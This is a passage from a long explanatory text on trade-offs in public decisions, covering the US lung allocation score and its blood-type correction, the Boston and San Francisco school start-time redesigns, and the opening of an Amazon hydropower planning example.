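| Prior living donor | – | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The committee's published answers add up to 91 percent rather than 100. Alcorn puts the committee's total for the three equity attributes (biology, children and living donors) at 54 percent, which would fit if the figure for biology were 19 instead of 10.

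In the participants' column, six groups count equally, so that hospital professionals do not dominate. Equal weighting was also a judgment, because the groups disagreed. Only hospital professionals put urgency first. Staff of the organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, gave top priority to prior living donors, whom every other group ranked last or second to last. Alcorn warned the committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll.

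Distance came out at 81 percent in the old system because the analysts compared a candidate next door to the donor with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over a more realistic range, distance was still the largest factor but counted for far less. A weight is meaningful only together with the range it covers, but participants were weighing attributes while the committee was still building the scales that would turn them into points.

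### How the MIT team drew the curves

The committee could predict the effects of a set of weights by simulating it. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses transplant data under a federal contract, has a program that replays past donors and candidates. It simulates offering each lung to candidates in ranked order, estimates who accepts, and counts the deaths. Committees had usually proposed a few policies, looked at the simulated results, and revised what they disliked. In the first round for lungs, the weight on placement efficiency ranged from 6 percent to 40 percent, and the committee had little evidence of what the weights in between would do.

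A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reversed the procedure. Members would discuss the outcomes they wanted, and a computer would look for weights that produced them. Simulation was too slow to run at every step of such a search, so the team replaced it with an approximation. They drew many random sets of weights, simulated each one, and fitted a formula for every outcome, such as

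deaths ≈ β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₆w₆ + γ.

The β's and γ are chosen to keep the average squared error small. Once every outcome has such a formula, finding the best weights is a linear optimisation problem, which a computer can solve almost instantly.

In Papalexopoulos and colleagues' published example, the computer minimises deaths subject to limits on everything else. The median distance may not exceed 167 nautical miles, its value under the old policy. Gaps in transplant rates between age groups, sexes, height groups and blood types may not exceed their old size. Children's transplant rate must be at least (1 + α) times its old value. Each value of α gives one policy, and repeating the calculation for many values traces a curve of deaths against children's access. This is the constraint method from the transit example.

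Straight-line formulas cannot represent an effect that levels off, and the team found that children's results stopped improving once the weight given to children passed about 15 percent.

The team also built a dashboard for setting targets. One example minimizes deaths while keeping the median distance to at most 200 nautical miles and preserving access for young children. The resulting policy cuts simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. If no policy meets all the targets, the dashboard returns the policy with the smallest total miss, much like the reference point method.

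### What the committee saw and asked in March 2021

The team presented its curves on 25 March 2021. According to the minutes from OPTN (2021), one optimised policy cut deaths by 5 percent without lengthening the median journey. The most influential curve plotted deaths against distance and bent where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10 percent. Lowering the weight below that point made lungs travel farther but saved few additional lives, while raising it above that point shortened journeys but quickly increased deaths.

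People who disagree about how many miles a life is worth can still agree on the policy at a sharp bend like this one, just as transit plan B was the best choice over a wide range of prices for a minute. The consultants found the bend again when they replaced distance with transport cost or with the share of lungs that would be flown, and took this as evidence that the result was robust. Both measures depend on distance, however, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

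The members' questions went beyond picking a point. One asked whether children needed the weight of about 30 percent that earlier modelling had given them, which put them ahead of everyone else. The consultants replied that 15 to 20 percent would have the same effect. Another member asked whether the committee could depart from the pairwise comparison results. It could, because the comparisons were only one piece of evidence.

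The longest discussion in the minutes was about blood type. People with type O can receive only type O lungs, which people with any other type can also receive. Members worried that type O candidates would lose out if everyone competed for the same lungs. But the team's analysis suggested that more weight on biology would widen the gaps between blood types, and one possibility was a weight of zero. The committee also didn't want to offer every type O lung to all type O candidates before offering it to a sicker person of another type. It settled on a small priority for blood type, 5 points out of 100.

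The committee then asked the SRTR to simulate six more policies in detail, using candidates from 2018 and 2019. The policies combined three weights on placement efficiency (10, 15 and 20 percent) with two ratios of urgency to survival after transplant (1:1 and 2:1). Valapour and colleagues report 435 deaths on the waiting list under the simulated old system. With a 10 percent weight on placement efficiency, deaths fell to 231 when urgency counted twice as much as survival after transplant, and to 260 when the two counted equally.

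The committee chose to weight urgency and survival after transplant equally. This meant 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list, but more lungs would go to people likely to live long after a transplant. The old score had weighted urgency twice as heavily as survival, and the committee's own answers in 2020 had favoured urgency even more strongly. No curve could show whether the change was right. The Board approved the policy in December 2021, and it took effect on 9 March 2023.

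### The judgments already inside the curves

By the time the committee saw a curve, people had already chosen the attributes, most of the rating scales and the outcomes to measure. For example, they had decided to count five years of survival after a transplant, where the old score counted one. Adjusting the weights could not settle whether five years was the right period. The simulations predicted that the share of recipients aged 65 or over would fall from 36 percent to between 30 and 33. In a comment on HRSA's website in 2026, two directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital objected that older people with scarred lungs may not live as long as younger recipients but still benefit greatly.

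The MIT team also chose how to measure fairness. It defined disparity as the largest gap between any two groups' transplant rates, and the limits in its published example allow the old policy's gaps to continue. A committee that thought those gaps unjust would have needed tighter limits, which would have moved the curve.

The search also limited the committee's options. It varied the six weights but not the rating scales, so its frontier contained only the best policies that the existing scales allowed. After seeing the results, the committee still had to choose the weights on distance, children and blood type, and the balance between urgency and survival. But it could not use the frontier to choose a better scale for blood type, because every policy there used the same one.

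### Why type O patients fell behind

The committee received the first monitoring report in July 2023. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) compares the three months before the new policy with the three months after. Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276 and rose for every other type. About half of the candidates had type O blood, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8 percent to 35.4 percent. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 percent to 67.5 percent.

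The simulations had predicted the opposite. Valapour and colleagues expected the type O transplant rate to rise from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93. SRTR staff traced the error to their simulator, which let patients receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood types. Many of the predicted type O transplants could never have taken place. The real matching system screened blood types correctly, so nobody received an incompatible lung because of the error.

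The rating scale made things worse. If a candidate could not accept lungs from a share p of donors, the rating was (100ᵖ − 1)/99, a steep curve that reserved most of the points for people with almost no compatible donors. Type O candidates cannot accept lungs from half of all donors, the largest share for any blood type. Their rating was 0.091, so nobody could earn more than about 9 percent of the points for blood type. Type O candidates got 0.455 of a point out of 100, and type A candidates got 0.0455. A small difference in urgency or distance could easily outweigh that 0.41-point advantage.

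The committee chose the steep curve so that a given share of unsuitable donors would earn the same points whether the cause was blood type, height, or antibodies that make a patient's body reject many donors' lungs. That share reflects how many donors can give to a patient, but it doesn't account for how many other patients are competing for the same lungs. The old system had protected type O candidates by generally offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type. The new one replaced that protection with less than half a point.

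The committee had discussed type O candidates at length and measured the transplant rate by blood type, so the objective was not omitted. The main failure was a wrong prediction, which hid the effects of a badly shaped rating scale. Swanner confirms that the committee considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because the simulations showed type O patients doing well. The MIT curves also supported a low weight, although they came from an older version of the simulator and Swanner traces the error to the 2021 version.

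A correct simulation would have shown the problem, but changing the weights would hardly have solved it. To give type O candidates five points on the old scale, the committee would have had to assign blood type a weight of 55 out of 100.

### Correcting the scale

The committee kept the weight at 5 and changed the scale. It rescaled the shares of unsuitable donors so that type O's share became 1, then applied a gentler curve, (25ᵘ − 1)/24, where u is the rescaled share.

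| Blood type | Unsuitable donors | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Before choosing this scale, the committee reviewed corrected simulations from the MIT team and an SRTR analysis that reordered real match lists from spring 2023. It wanted to improve access for type O candidates without losing the predicted reduction in deaths or greatly increasing travel distance. After two weeks of public comment, the Board approved the change on 22 September 2023, and it took effect on 27 September.

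The change also broke the rule that patients get equal points if equal shares of donors are unsuitable for them. A patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors still gets less than half a point for that, while a patient with type O blood gets five for blood type. The committee presumably thought the change was worth it, but it made a new trade-off as well as fixing a bug.

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about six and a half months on either side of the correction. The transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29 percent after adjustment for differences between patients, but was still the lowest of any blood type. They also estimated that if the corrected scale had applied from the start, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 49 fewer. By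 the same estimate, 4.6 fewer type O candidates and 4.1 more type A candidates would have died, and total deaths would not have changed.

Estimates of the harm differ. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the network estimated a shortfall of roughly 35 type O transplants in the first three months and did not raise the figure in its six-month report, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138. Lyden and colleagues compare the original scale with the corrected one, under which type O patients still lagged, so their figure does not show how much these patients lost relative to the old system.

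The policy seems to have worked well for candidates as a whole. HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that transplants rose from 281 per 100 patient-years in the year before the policy to 327 in its first year, while deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick fell from 24 to 17. According to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, survival six months after a transplant did not change. These are before-and-after comparisons, so changes in donor supply or surgical practice may account for part of the gain. The forecasts were right that fewer people would die waiting but wrong that the overall transplant rate would fall.

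The committee returned to blood type in October 2025. Minutes from OPTN (2025) show that access had improved for everyone over two years, but less for type O than for the rest. In new simulations that varied the weight on blood type from 0 to 50 percent, a higher weight narrowed the gap without adding deaths or distance. This time the analysts could also optimise the rating scale. The committee still had to decide what "equal access" meant. Waiting times and transplant rates differed between blood types, but the share of candidates who eventually got a transplant hardly did. One member asked which weight would be best on all three measures.

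### A formula ranks the patients

Once the committee sets the weights, the computer applies them to everyone. A candidate under 18 gets 20 points for age, equal to 80 percent of the full range for medical urgency, whether or not a physician would make that trade between the two patients being compared. The radiotherapy team in Amsterdam could adjust a plan when they knew something about the patient that the scores missed, but the lung committee can't do this because it never sees the patients its formula ranks.

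Using a formula makes sense because matching goes on day and night, and two patients with the same ratings should get the same score wherever they are treated. It also spares physicians from choosing between two named people, one of whom may be their own patient.

Physicians can still ask a review board for extra points if the score misrepresents a patient's condition. Registrations with such a request rose from 38 to 120 in the first three months, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Transplant programmes can decline an offer, and organ procurement organisations sometimes skip candidates and give the lungs to someone further down the list. The network calls this allocation out of sequence, and it happened to about 15 percent of lungs in 2024.

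HRSA thinks the policy is partly to blame. The first 25 candidates on a typical list came from about 8 transplant programmes under the old system and about 15 under the new one. Each candidate's programme is given time to respond to an offer, so a coordinator may need 11 hours to get through 20 candidates. HRSA's representatives suspect that some organisations go straight to a hospital that is likely to accept.

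Committee members doubted that explanation. Most skipping happens near the top of the list, before a coordinator has contacted many hospitals. A representative of one organisation said it had placed only five lungs out of sequence that year, four of them because the family or the donor hospital had run out of time. Compliance had also been improving for two months without a policy change.

Whoever is right, the 2021 curves included miles, transport costs and flights, but not the work of placing a lung, such as how many hospitals a coordinator would have to call. Omitting this objective mattered because the people carrying out the ranking did not have to follow it.

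### The Board moves the weight

In October 2025 the Board asked the committee to make lungs easier to place. The committee considered weights on placement efficiency from 0 to 100 percent. With the existing scales, raising this weight shortened journeys but probably increased deaths on the waiting list and left type O candidates worse off. The committee opposed any change to the score that it expected to increase deaths (OPTN 2025, minutes of 30 October).

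The analysts returned with three new rating scales for distance. On one, the points dropped to a quarter of the maximum between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. At a weight of 15 percent, this scale cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and the number of programmes in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of error. An SRTR representative warned that the death count might not reflect all the harm, since patients who wait longer can be much sicker when they get a transplant.

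On 17 November, twelve members voted for no change while they monitored the trend (OPTN, 2025). When asked which option they would take if they had to choose one, nine picked the 15 percent weight and three abstained. Three days later, the Board adopted a 15 percent weight as an emergency action. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the five added points came from reducing every other weight in proportion, so urgency fell from 25 to 23.6 points and blood type from 5 to 4.7.

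The committee and the Board had the same simulations but disagreed about what the results justified. The committee gave priority to avoiding deaths on the waiting list. HRSA's representatives wanted hospitals and procurement organisations to follow the rules, and one told the committee that skipping patients had exposed the network to legal liability, and that the costs took money away from patients. No curve plotted the risk of more deaths against compliance, because nobody could predict how much a shorter list would improve compliance.

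The change took effect about six months after the vote. In *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation urged patients to oppose it before public comment closed on 3 July 2026. The Board was then to vote on making it permanent. Critics objected that the Board had overruled its own experts and acted before hearing from the public. Neeraj Sinha commented on HRSA's website that nobody had modelled how the original policy, the correction and the new weights would together affect type O patients. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University have since modelled the higher weight on distance, and Respiratory Therapy reports that this weight pushes type O and other hard-to-match patients further down the list.

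UNOS had meant to score candidates for other organs in the same way, but hearts were still allocated by six urgency categories in October 2026. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a proposal by Lyden and others to rank heart candidates by a score based on five laboratory measurements and four devices that support the heart. The score predicted deaths better than the six categories did, but it measures only medical urgency. A committee that wanted a composite score for hearts would still have to decide how to weigh urgency against distance, biology and survival after the transplant.

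## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

The lung committee chose weights for six attributes already on its list. A school district changing its start times has more trouble listing what matters, because many families discover their objections only when they see a schedule. Boston and San Francisco both redesigned their start times with Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who began this work as doctoral students at MIT. Boston announced a new schedule in December 2017 and withdrew it about two weeks later. San Francisco introduced one in August 2021 and still uses its three start times.

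### Why start times and bus costs go together

A school bus usually carries students from only one school at a time, but it can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. If three nearby schools need ten buses each, the district needs 30 buses when all three start at 8:30, but only ten when they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Moving the last school from 9:30 to 8:30 would require ten more buses, unless the school already starting at 8:30 moved to 9:30. A district that wants high schools to start later without paying for more buses therefore usually has to start some elementary schools earlier.

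With three possible start times, ten schools can have 59,049 different schedules, and Boston's 125 schools can have about 4 × 10⁵⁹. Planners have to work out the bus routes to find out what any one schedule costs. In Boston this took ten people more than 3,000 hours, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019), so they could not repeat it for each alternative.

Boston's school district left most start times alone for decades. A 1990 policy put every school into one of three groups, which were supposed to swap start times every five years. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the district never enforced the swaps.

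### Routing the buses, then choosing the times

In 2017 Boston Public Schools held a competition for better ways to plan its buses, and the MIT team won. The team's program first assigns students to stops within walking distance, using as few stops as possible. It then links each school's stops into several alternative sets of bus trips, all from the Pareto frontier between the number of buses and the average riding time. A set with short trips may use more buses for that school, but each bus is free sooner and can reach another school in time.

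Finally, the program picks one set of trips for each school so that the whole district needs few buses, and plans an itinerary for every bus. Here an algorithm chooses the point on each school's small frontier, and nobody needs to see it. In the team's experiments, computing two sets per school and choosing between them based on what was best for the whole district gave results 20 percent better than using each school's own best set.

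The program could serve Boston with 530 buses, compared with 650 in the planners' manual solution. The district took 50 buses off the road in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that the district's routing staff still adjust the results because they know the streets and deal with drivers, principals and parents.

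Choosing start times is harder, since every new schedule changes which trips a bus can combine. Computing all the routes again for each schedule would take too long, so the team used an approximation. For every pair of schools and every pair of start times, the program estimates how hard it would be for the same buses to serve both. It can also attach a cost to a single school's start time, for example to a high school that starts before 8:00. The total for one objective is

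Σ c(S, t_S) + Σ c(S, t_S, S′, t_S′),

where t_S is the start time of school S, the first sum runs over schools and the second over pairs of schools. The program minimises a weighted average of such totals, one for each objective.

The method starts with a schedule, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves. It does not guarantee the best schedule, but it came close in tests on invented districts when the team ran it from several starting points. For Boston, it found a schedule that needed only 450 buses.

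### Boston sets its priorities first

The district surveyed families about start times and could have tried to give them the times they wanted. Most preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but preferences varied widely even within a single school. The MIT team plotted a curve of the number of buses against a score for how well a schedule matched these preferences. Raising the score by one point could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, this was the first time the district had been able to see any of the trade-offs in choosing start times.

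Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates, so a schedule with a high preference score would have catered disproportionately to better-off families.

The district turned to broader goals drawn from public engagement that began in 2016. It wanted as many high school students as possible to start after 8:00 and as few elementary students as possible to finish after 4:00. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special education students, direct savings on buses to classrooms, and do all of this equitably.

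The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs among these goals, and the district compared several scenarios before choosing one. The search may still have missed some schedules on the frontier, just as varying the weights missed transit plan E.

The School Committee, the district's governing board, unanimously approved the criteria in December 2017, and the district published times for individual schools the same month. The district expected the share of high school students starting before 8:00 to fall from 74 percent to 6 percent, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 to fall from 33 percent to 15 percent. The researchers estimated that up to $18 million could go back into classrooms.

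Families had taken part only in discussing goals, and most parents saw one finished schedule without the trade-offs that officials saw. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman counts 17 community meetings and about 10,000 people consulted. But the consultations had not made clear how the shifts would affect students' schedules, and families never had a chance to try out the model.

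### The schedule comes out

WBUR (2017) reported that the new schedule changed the start times of 105 of the 125 schools and that some elementary schools were to open at 7:15. The Boston Teachers Union calculated that nearly half of all elementary students would have started at 7:30 or earlier. Some schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and some parents with children at different schools would have faced three separate bus schedules.

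More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Parents filled a four-hour School Committee meeting, some carrying signs that read "Families over algorithms". The district then called ten more public meetings, this time about the actual schedule. On 22 December, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan.

He wrote to families that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", GBH reported in *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017). Parents also complained that children who finished earlier would need more after-school care. Officials had moved elementary schools earlier to keep busing costs down. If the parents were right, they would have paid for part of that saving themselves, but the model counted only the district's costs.

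None of the district's goals concerned how far a school's start time would move. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* adds that the plan did not account for whether parents could get to work on time or manage several children's schedules. The district therefore left disruption out of its objectives, although the MIT model could have included it. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) measures the disruption to a school as the number of minutes between its old and new start times, so a move from 9:30 to 7:15 counts as 135 and a move from 8:30 to 8:15 counts as 15. Boston's program could have added a penalty for each school based on this measure, and another for each pair of schools that share many families but start far apart.

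Including disruption would have made the conflict visible without removing it. Goodman thinks that if people could have worked with an early version of the model, they might have put stability ahead of change, and that more stability would have meant less equity.

Under Boston's old schedule, elementary school children in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. Across neighbourhoods, the correlation between household income and elementary start time was 0.78. Disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Most families liked a start between 8:00 and 9:00, but this was the most common slot only among white students, 39 percent of whom had it. The new plan would have given it to about 54 percent of students in every major racial and ethnic group.

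Some people therefore think the protests came from families defending an advantage. MIT professor Joichi Ito had co-signed an article criticising the plan, but he changed his mind after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that they showed him a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, although white families make up only about 15 percent of the school system. He also suspects that families who gained from the plan paid less attention to it, which would make the protests a poor guide to what families as a whole thought.

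However, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights group, the Lawyers' Committee, also opposed the plan. They argued that lower-income households would find it harder to adjust because they had less flexibility. The plan spread the popular start times evenly, but families with the same start time can differ greatly in how easily they rearrange work and child care. As with "equal access" to donor lungs, people who all wanted equity disagreed about how to measure it.

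It is unclear whether the public would have accepted the plan if it had seen the trade-offs earlier. Ito thinks people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall, though he doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reports that, before the district commissioned the algorithm, few parents knew that later high schools would mean earlier elementary schools. The newspaper built a simulation that let readers balance cost, parents' preferences and student health, but the district had already dropped the plan. Goodman concedes that too many families might have rejected it however well the district explained it.

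Bertsimas and colleagues had hoped that an agreed standard would free officials from pressure by interest groups. But the public had discussed the standard without seeing what it implied. Supporting more sleep for teenagers is much easier than judging how much of it would justify a 7:15 start at your own child's school.

### Who knows the aims and who can solve the problem

San Francisco's chief of operations contacted Delarue in December 2020, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia business school where he now teaches. A new California law required that, by July 2022, middle schools start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30. The district's schools started at 18 or 19 different times, which made it hard to reuse buses.

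Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian, who describes such projects as a chicken-and-egg problem. In an early abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian writes that policymakers understand the objectives and constraints but cannot find good schedules, while researchers have the algorithms but do not know enough about the policy. Officials cannot say how much a later start is worth without knowing what the district would have to give up for it, and researchers cannot compute that without knowing what officials consider a good schedule.

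In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Lian, Delarue and Martin (2025) build a mathematical model of this collaboration and argue that the two sides should depend on each other as little as possible. Suppose the researchers need a day to test an official's new idea, and both sides meet once a week to discuss the result. Twenty ideas then take twenty weeks. A faster computer that tested each idea in a minute wouldn't shorten this, because the delay comes from waiting for the meeting. If the official could test ideas alone, it might take an afternoon. The researchers therefore advise districts to invest in interactive tools before faster algorithms.

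Speed still mattered in San Francisco, because people are unlikely to explore schedules with a tool that takes half an hour to respond. The first element of the framework is therefore a fast algorithm that finds a schedule for specified objectives. The team approximated transportation costs much more simply than in Boston, which cut the time for one schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. The team also accepted schedules that fit the bus budget instead of looking for the cheapest.

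The second element is a large and varied set of near-optimal schedules, which are slightly worse than the best one on the model's objectives. The team narrowed more than a septillion possibilities down to a few thousand. Unlike a Pareto frontier, this set can include dominated schedules. For example, a schedule might need two more buses than another and be no better on anything the model measures, but let nearby elementary schools finish at the same time, which would help a district that wants to train their teachers together. Officials can discover that they prefer such a schedule only if it is included in the set.

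The third element is an interface that lets policymakers explore the schedules without the researchers. In San Francisco, this was a Google spreadsheet where officials ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted and got back the best schedules that met them. The district chose its new start times within about four months of the first contact.

### What people found out by looking at schedules

Lian originally described policymakers as people who know their objectives. By the time the study appeared, the researchers said that policy experts face competing objectives that are "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized". If so, an official who states all her priorities at the start will leave some out and get others wrong, however well the researchers listen. The tool then also has to help officials work out what they want. The editors of the journal *Management Science* call this "objective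 discovery" in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

Under San Francisco's final schedule, many nearby elementary schools now finish at the same time in the afternoon so that their teachers can attend professional development together. This priority had little to do with buses or teenagers' sleep. It is unclear from UVA Darden's account whether officials had it in mind from the beginning or thought of it while trying out schedules. Either way, they could ask for it without waiting for the researchers to build a new model.

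The researchers also changed how they treated the cost of buses, which was one of the quantities to minimise in Boston but became more like a limit in San Francisco. Officials there could use other criteria to choose among the schedules that were cheap enough.

Boston offers clearer examples of people revising their objectives, though the most important revision came too late. The district saw from the curve of buses against preferences that a schedule built around families' individual wishes would cost too much, and it left those wishes out of the final criteria. Chang did not recognise that the finished schedule caused more disruption than he had intended until the whole city had seen it and a petition against it had drawn 8,000 signatures. He had evidently cared about disruption all along, but had not known how much of it the other goals would require. If he had learned this from one of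 the scenarios, the team could have added a limit on disruption and run the program again.

San Francisco has had the same difficulty drawing its school zones, the areas that determine which schools families can choose. Often the zones can't meet all the constraints people want, so somebody has to decide which to relax. *Optimization Meets Participation* proposes a loop in which people state their goals and constraints, a computer draws zones that satisfy them, and people change their demands after looking at the map.

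In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested a conversational version of the idea on a small example based on San Francisco, with ten schools and three start times. One language model played a stakeholder, such as a principal or a parent, while another proposed schedules. Each simulated stakeholder had a hidden formula for how good a schedule was, but talked about schedules the way ordinary people do. The stakeholder ended up with the best possible schedule 65 percent of the time after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange in which it tried to mention everything relevant at once.

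The experiment supports exchanging proposals and reactions rather than asking for all preferences at the start. It doesn't show that people form new preferences during the conversation, because every simulated stakeholder's formula was fixed before it began. A real principal might change her mind about what a good schedule is, and then there would be no fixed answer to score the result against.

### What San Francisco gained

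The researchers put the savings on buses at more than $5 million a year, but the San Francisco Unified School District expected to save about $3 million (SFUSD 2021). A district spokesperson gave the same $3 million figure a year later in Piedmont Exedra's *Later start times present new challenges for school leaders*. The two estimates may use different baselines. The schedule brought the district into line with the state law a year early. The district's website still lists the same three start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30.

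It is harder to tell whether families were pleased. In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff at elementary and kindergarten-to-eighth-grade schools. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes in a survey of nearly 28,000 people. But Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's poster about the same project, analyses 6,304 responses. If the larger figure is the number of people invited, fewer than a quarter replied.

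Average satisfaction on the poster is 3.26 out of 5, slightly above neutral. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, those who got their second 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. African American families averaged 2.98 and Asian families 3.41. Correcting for over- and underrepresented groups hardly changed the overall average, but it can't correct for any difference in how likely happy and unhappy parents were to reply.

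Lian and colleagues count the survey as evidence that their approach works. It is reasonable evidence that elementary families found the schedule tolerable, but much weaker evidence that the interactive tool helped, since a schedule that one official drew up alone might have given just as many parents their first choice. The survey also left out middle and high schools, whose students the later start times were meant to help.

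### Two cities in different circumstances

Boston failed after presenting a single answer, and San Francisco succeeded after exploring many. This difference in approach may not explain the outcomes, because the two cities also proposed different changes under different conditions.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in the district | 125 | 133 |
| Schools with a new start time | 105 | 79 of 127 counted |
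| Largest changes | two hours or more | an hour or more, at 15 schools |
| Earliest start | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Time to compute one schedule | about 30 minutes | tens of seconds |
| Notice given to families | about nine months | less than three months |
| Legal deadline | none for start times | July 2022 |
| Previous school year | normal | largely remote |

Of the 127 schools in the San Francisco district's announcement, 48 kept their old start times and nine moved by less than ten minutes. The earliest start moved from 7:40 to 7:50, so no school started at 7:15. In Boston, a large share of families would have had to reorganise their mornings, which gave far more people a reason to protest.

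The pandemic also helped, because San Francisco's schools had not used their normal schedules for over a year. Delarue calls the reopening a chance to start with "a clean slate". The law gave officials a reason for the change that did not depend on an algorithm. Other large districts also changed their start times in 2021. In Philadelphia, the head of the principals' union said school leaders were "blindsided" by a decision to allow only three main start times, according to Chalkbeat's *Philadelphia school officials face community questions over school start time upheaval*. Denver went ahead despite complaints from families, according to Chalkbeat's *Denver is standardizing school start times to improve bus service*. So a district could change its schedule that year without the kind of process San Francisco used.

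The amount of notice also suggests that consultation alone does not explain the two cities' different reactions. San Francisco announced its times on 25 May for a school year that began on 16 August, while Boston's parents had nine months' notice. If late notice alone had caused the revolt in Boston, San Francisco should have had a worse one. Late notice probably does more damage when the changes are large.

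The interactive tool may still have contributed to the smaller changes. San Francisco's officials could see how far each school would move and look for another schedule that met the same budget, so they had a chance to avoid the worst cases before announcing anything. INFORMS lists disruption to existing routines among the criteria they could compare. Boston's officials also compared scenarios, but their criteria did not include disruption. Considering disruption while comparing schedules is the most plausible way that judgment during the search made a difference, though two cities are too few to prove it.

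### Whose choice was it?

Boston left the trade-offs to people. Officials chose the objectives, looked at scenarios and picked one, and Martin told MuckRock that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy". By the usual definition, the district was the decision-maker, and it got what it asked for. The families the schedule would have affected were not decision-makers, but they had enough political power to stop it.

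San Francisco did not clearly solve this problem, because accounts differ on who used the interactive tools. Drossman and colleagues write that the users included principals and parents, while UVA Darden and INFORMS describe them as policymakers and district leaders. By the latter two accounts, the people exploring the schedules were mainly officials who knew the schools well, and families could only hope that these officials had thought of their concerns. The survey of parents came months after the new times took effect.

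Goodman suggests giving families their own tool, in which a parent could ask for a later start at one school and see how that would affect the rest of the city, including which other children would have to start earlier. She also wants families to have a way to contest the result, something Boston's competition did not require entrants to build.

Such a tool would help each parent understand the trade-offs, but it would not combine their preferences. If every principal used it to pick a favourite schedule, a district could end up with 133 favourites. The principals who wanted 8:40 could not all have it without more buses, so somebody would still have to decide which schools open at 7:50.

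## Hydropower dams in the Amazon: six objectives and too many options

Planning hydropower for the Amazon basin involves far more combinations than the few thousand schedules San Francisco's officials could explore in a spreadsheet. The basin has 158 dams operating or under construction and another 351 proposed. To learn what good planning could have achieved from the start, a researcher has to treat all 509 as yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2⁵⁰⁹, or about 10¹⁵³, possible plans.

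*Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion* (Flecker, Shi and colleagues, 2022) approximates the Pareto frontier for this problem using six objectives, one for energy and five for environmental damage.

| Objective | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Energy | power the dams could produce at full output (installed capacity) |
| River connectivity | how much of the river network stays free of barriers to fish and boats |
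| Sediment transport | how much sediment the rivers still carry downstream |
| Flow regulation | how much of the yearly flow the reservoirs can hold back |
| Fish diversity | threat to stretches with many species or with species found in few other places |
| Greenhouse gases | emissions from the reservoirs |

The researchers picked these five kinds of damage because they could estimate each one at every site in the basin, so the available data partly determined which objectives the frontier included.

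### Building the frontier from the headwaters down

The algorithm relies on the tree shape of a river network, whose tributaries join on the way to the mouth. In *Efficiently Approximating the Pareto Frontier*, Wu, Gomes-Selman and colleagues cut this tree at every possible dam site and build up plans from the smallest tributaries to the mouth.

Suppose a river has a main stem of 100 kilometres and two tributaries. A dam on the first would produce 30 megawatts and cut off 60 kilometres. A dam on the second would produce 20 megawatts and cut off 80. If connectivity is the length of river that a fish can reach from the mouth, there are four plans:

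| Dams built | Energy (megawatts) | Connected river (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 240 |
| First only | 30 | 180 |
| Second only | 20 | 160 |
| Both | 50 | 100 |

Building only the first dam is better on both objectives than building only the second, so the algorithm discards the second-only plan. It can do this even if this river flows into a larger one, because any plan for the larger river that used only the second dam on this river would produce more energy with the first dam instead, and would lose no connectivity. At each junction, the algorithm combines the remaining plans from upstream, with and without the dams that connect them, and again discards the dominated ones.

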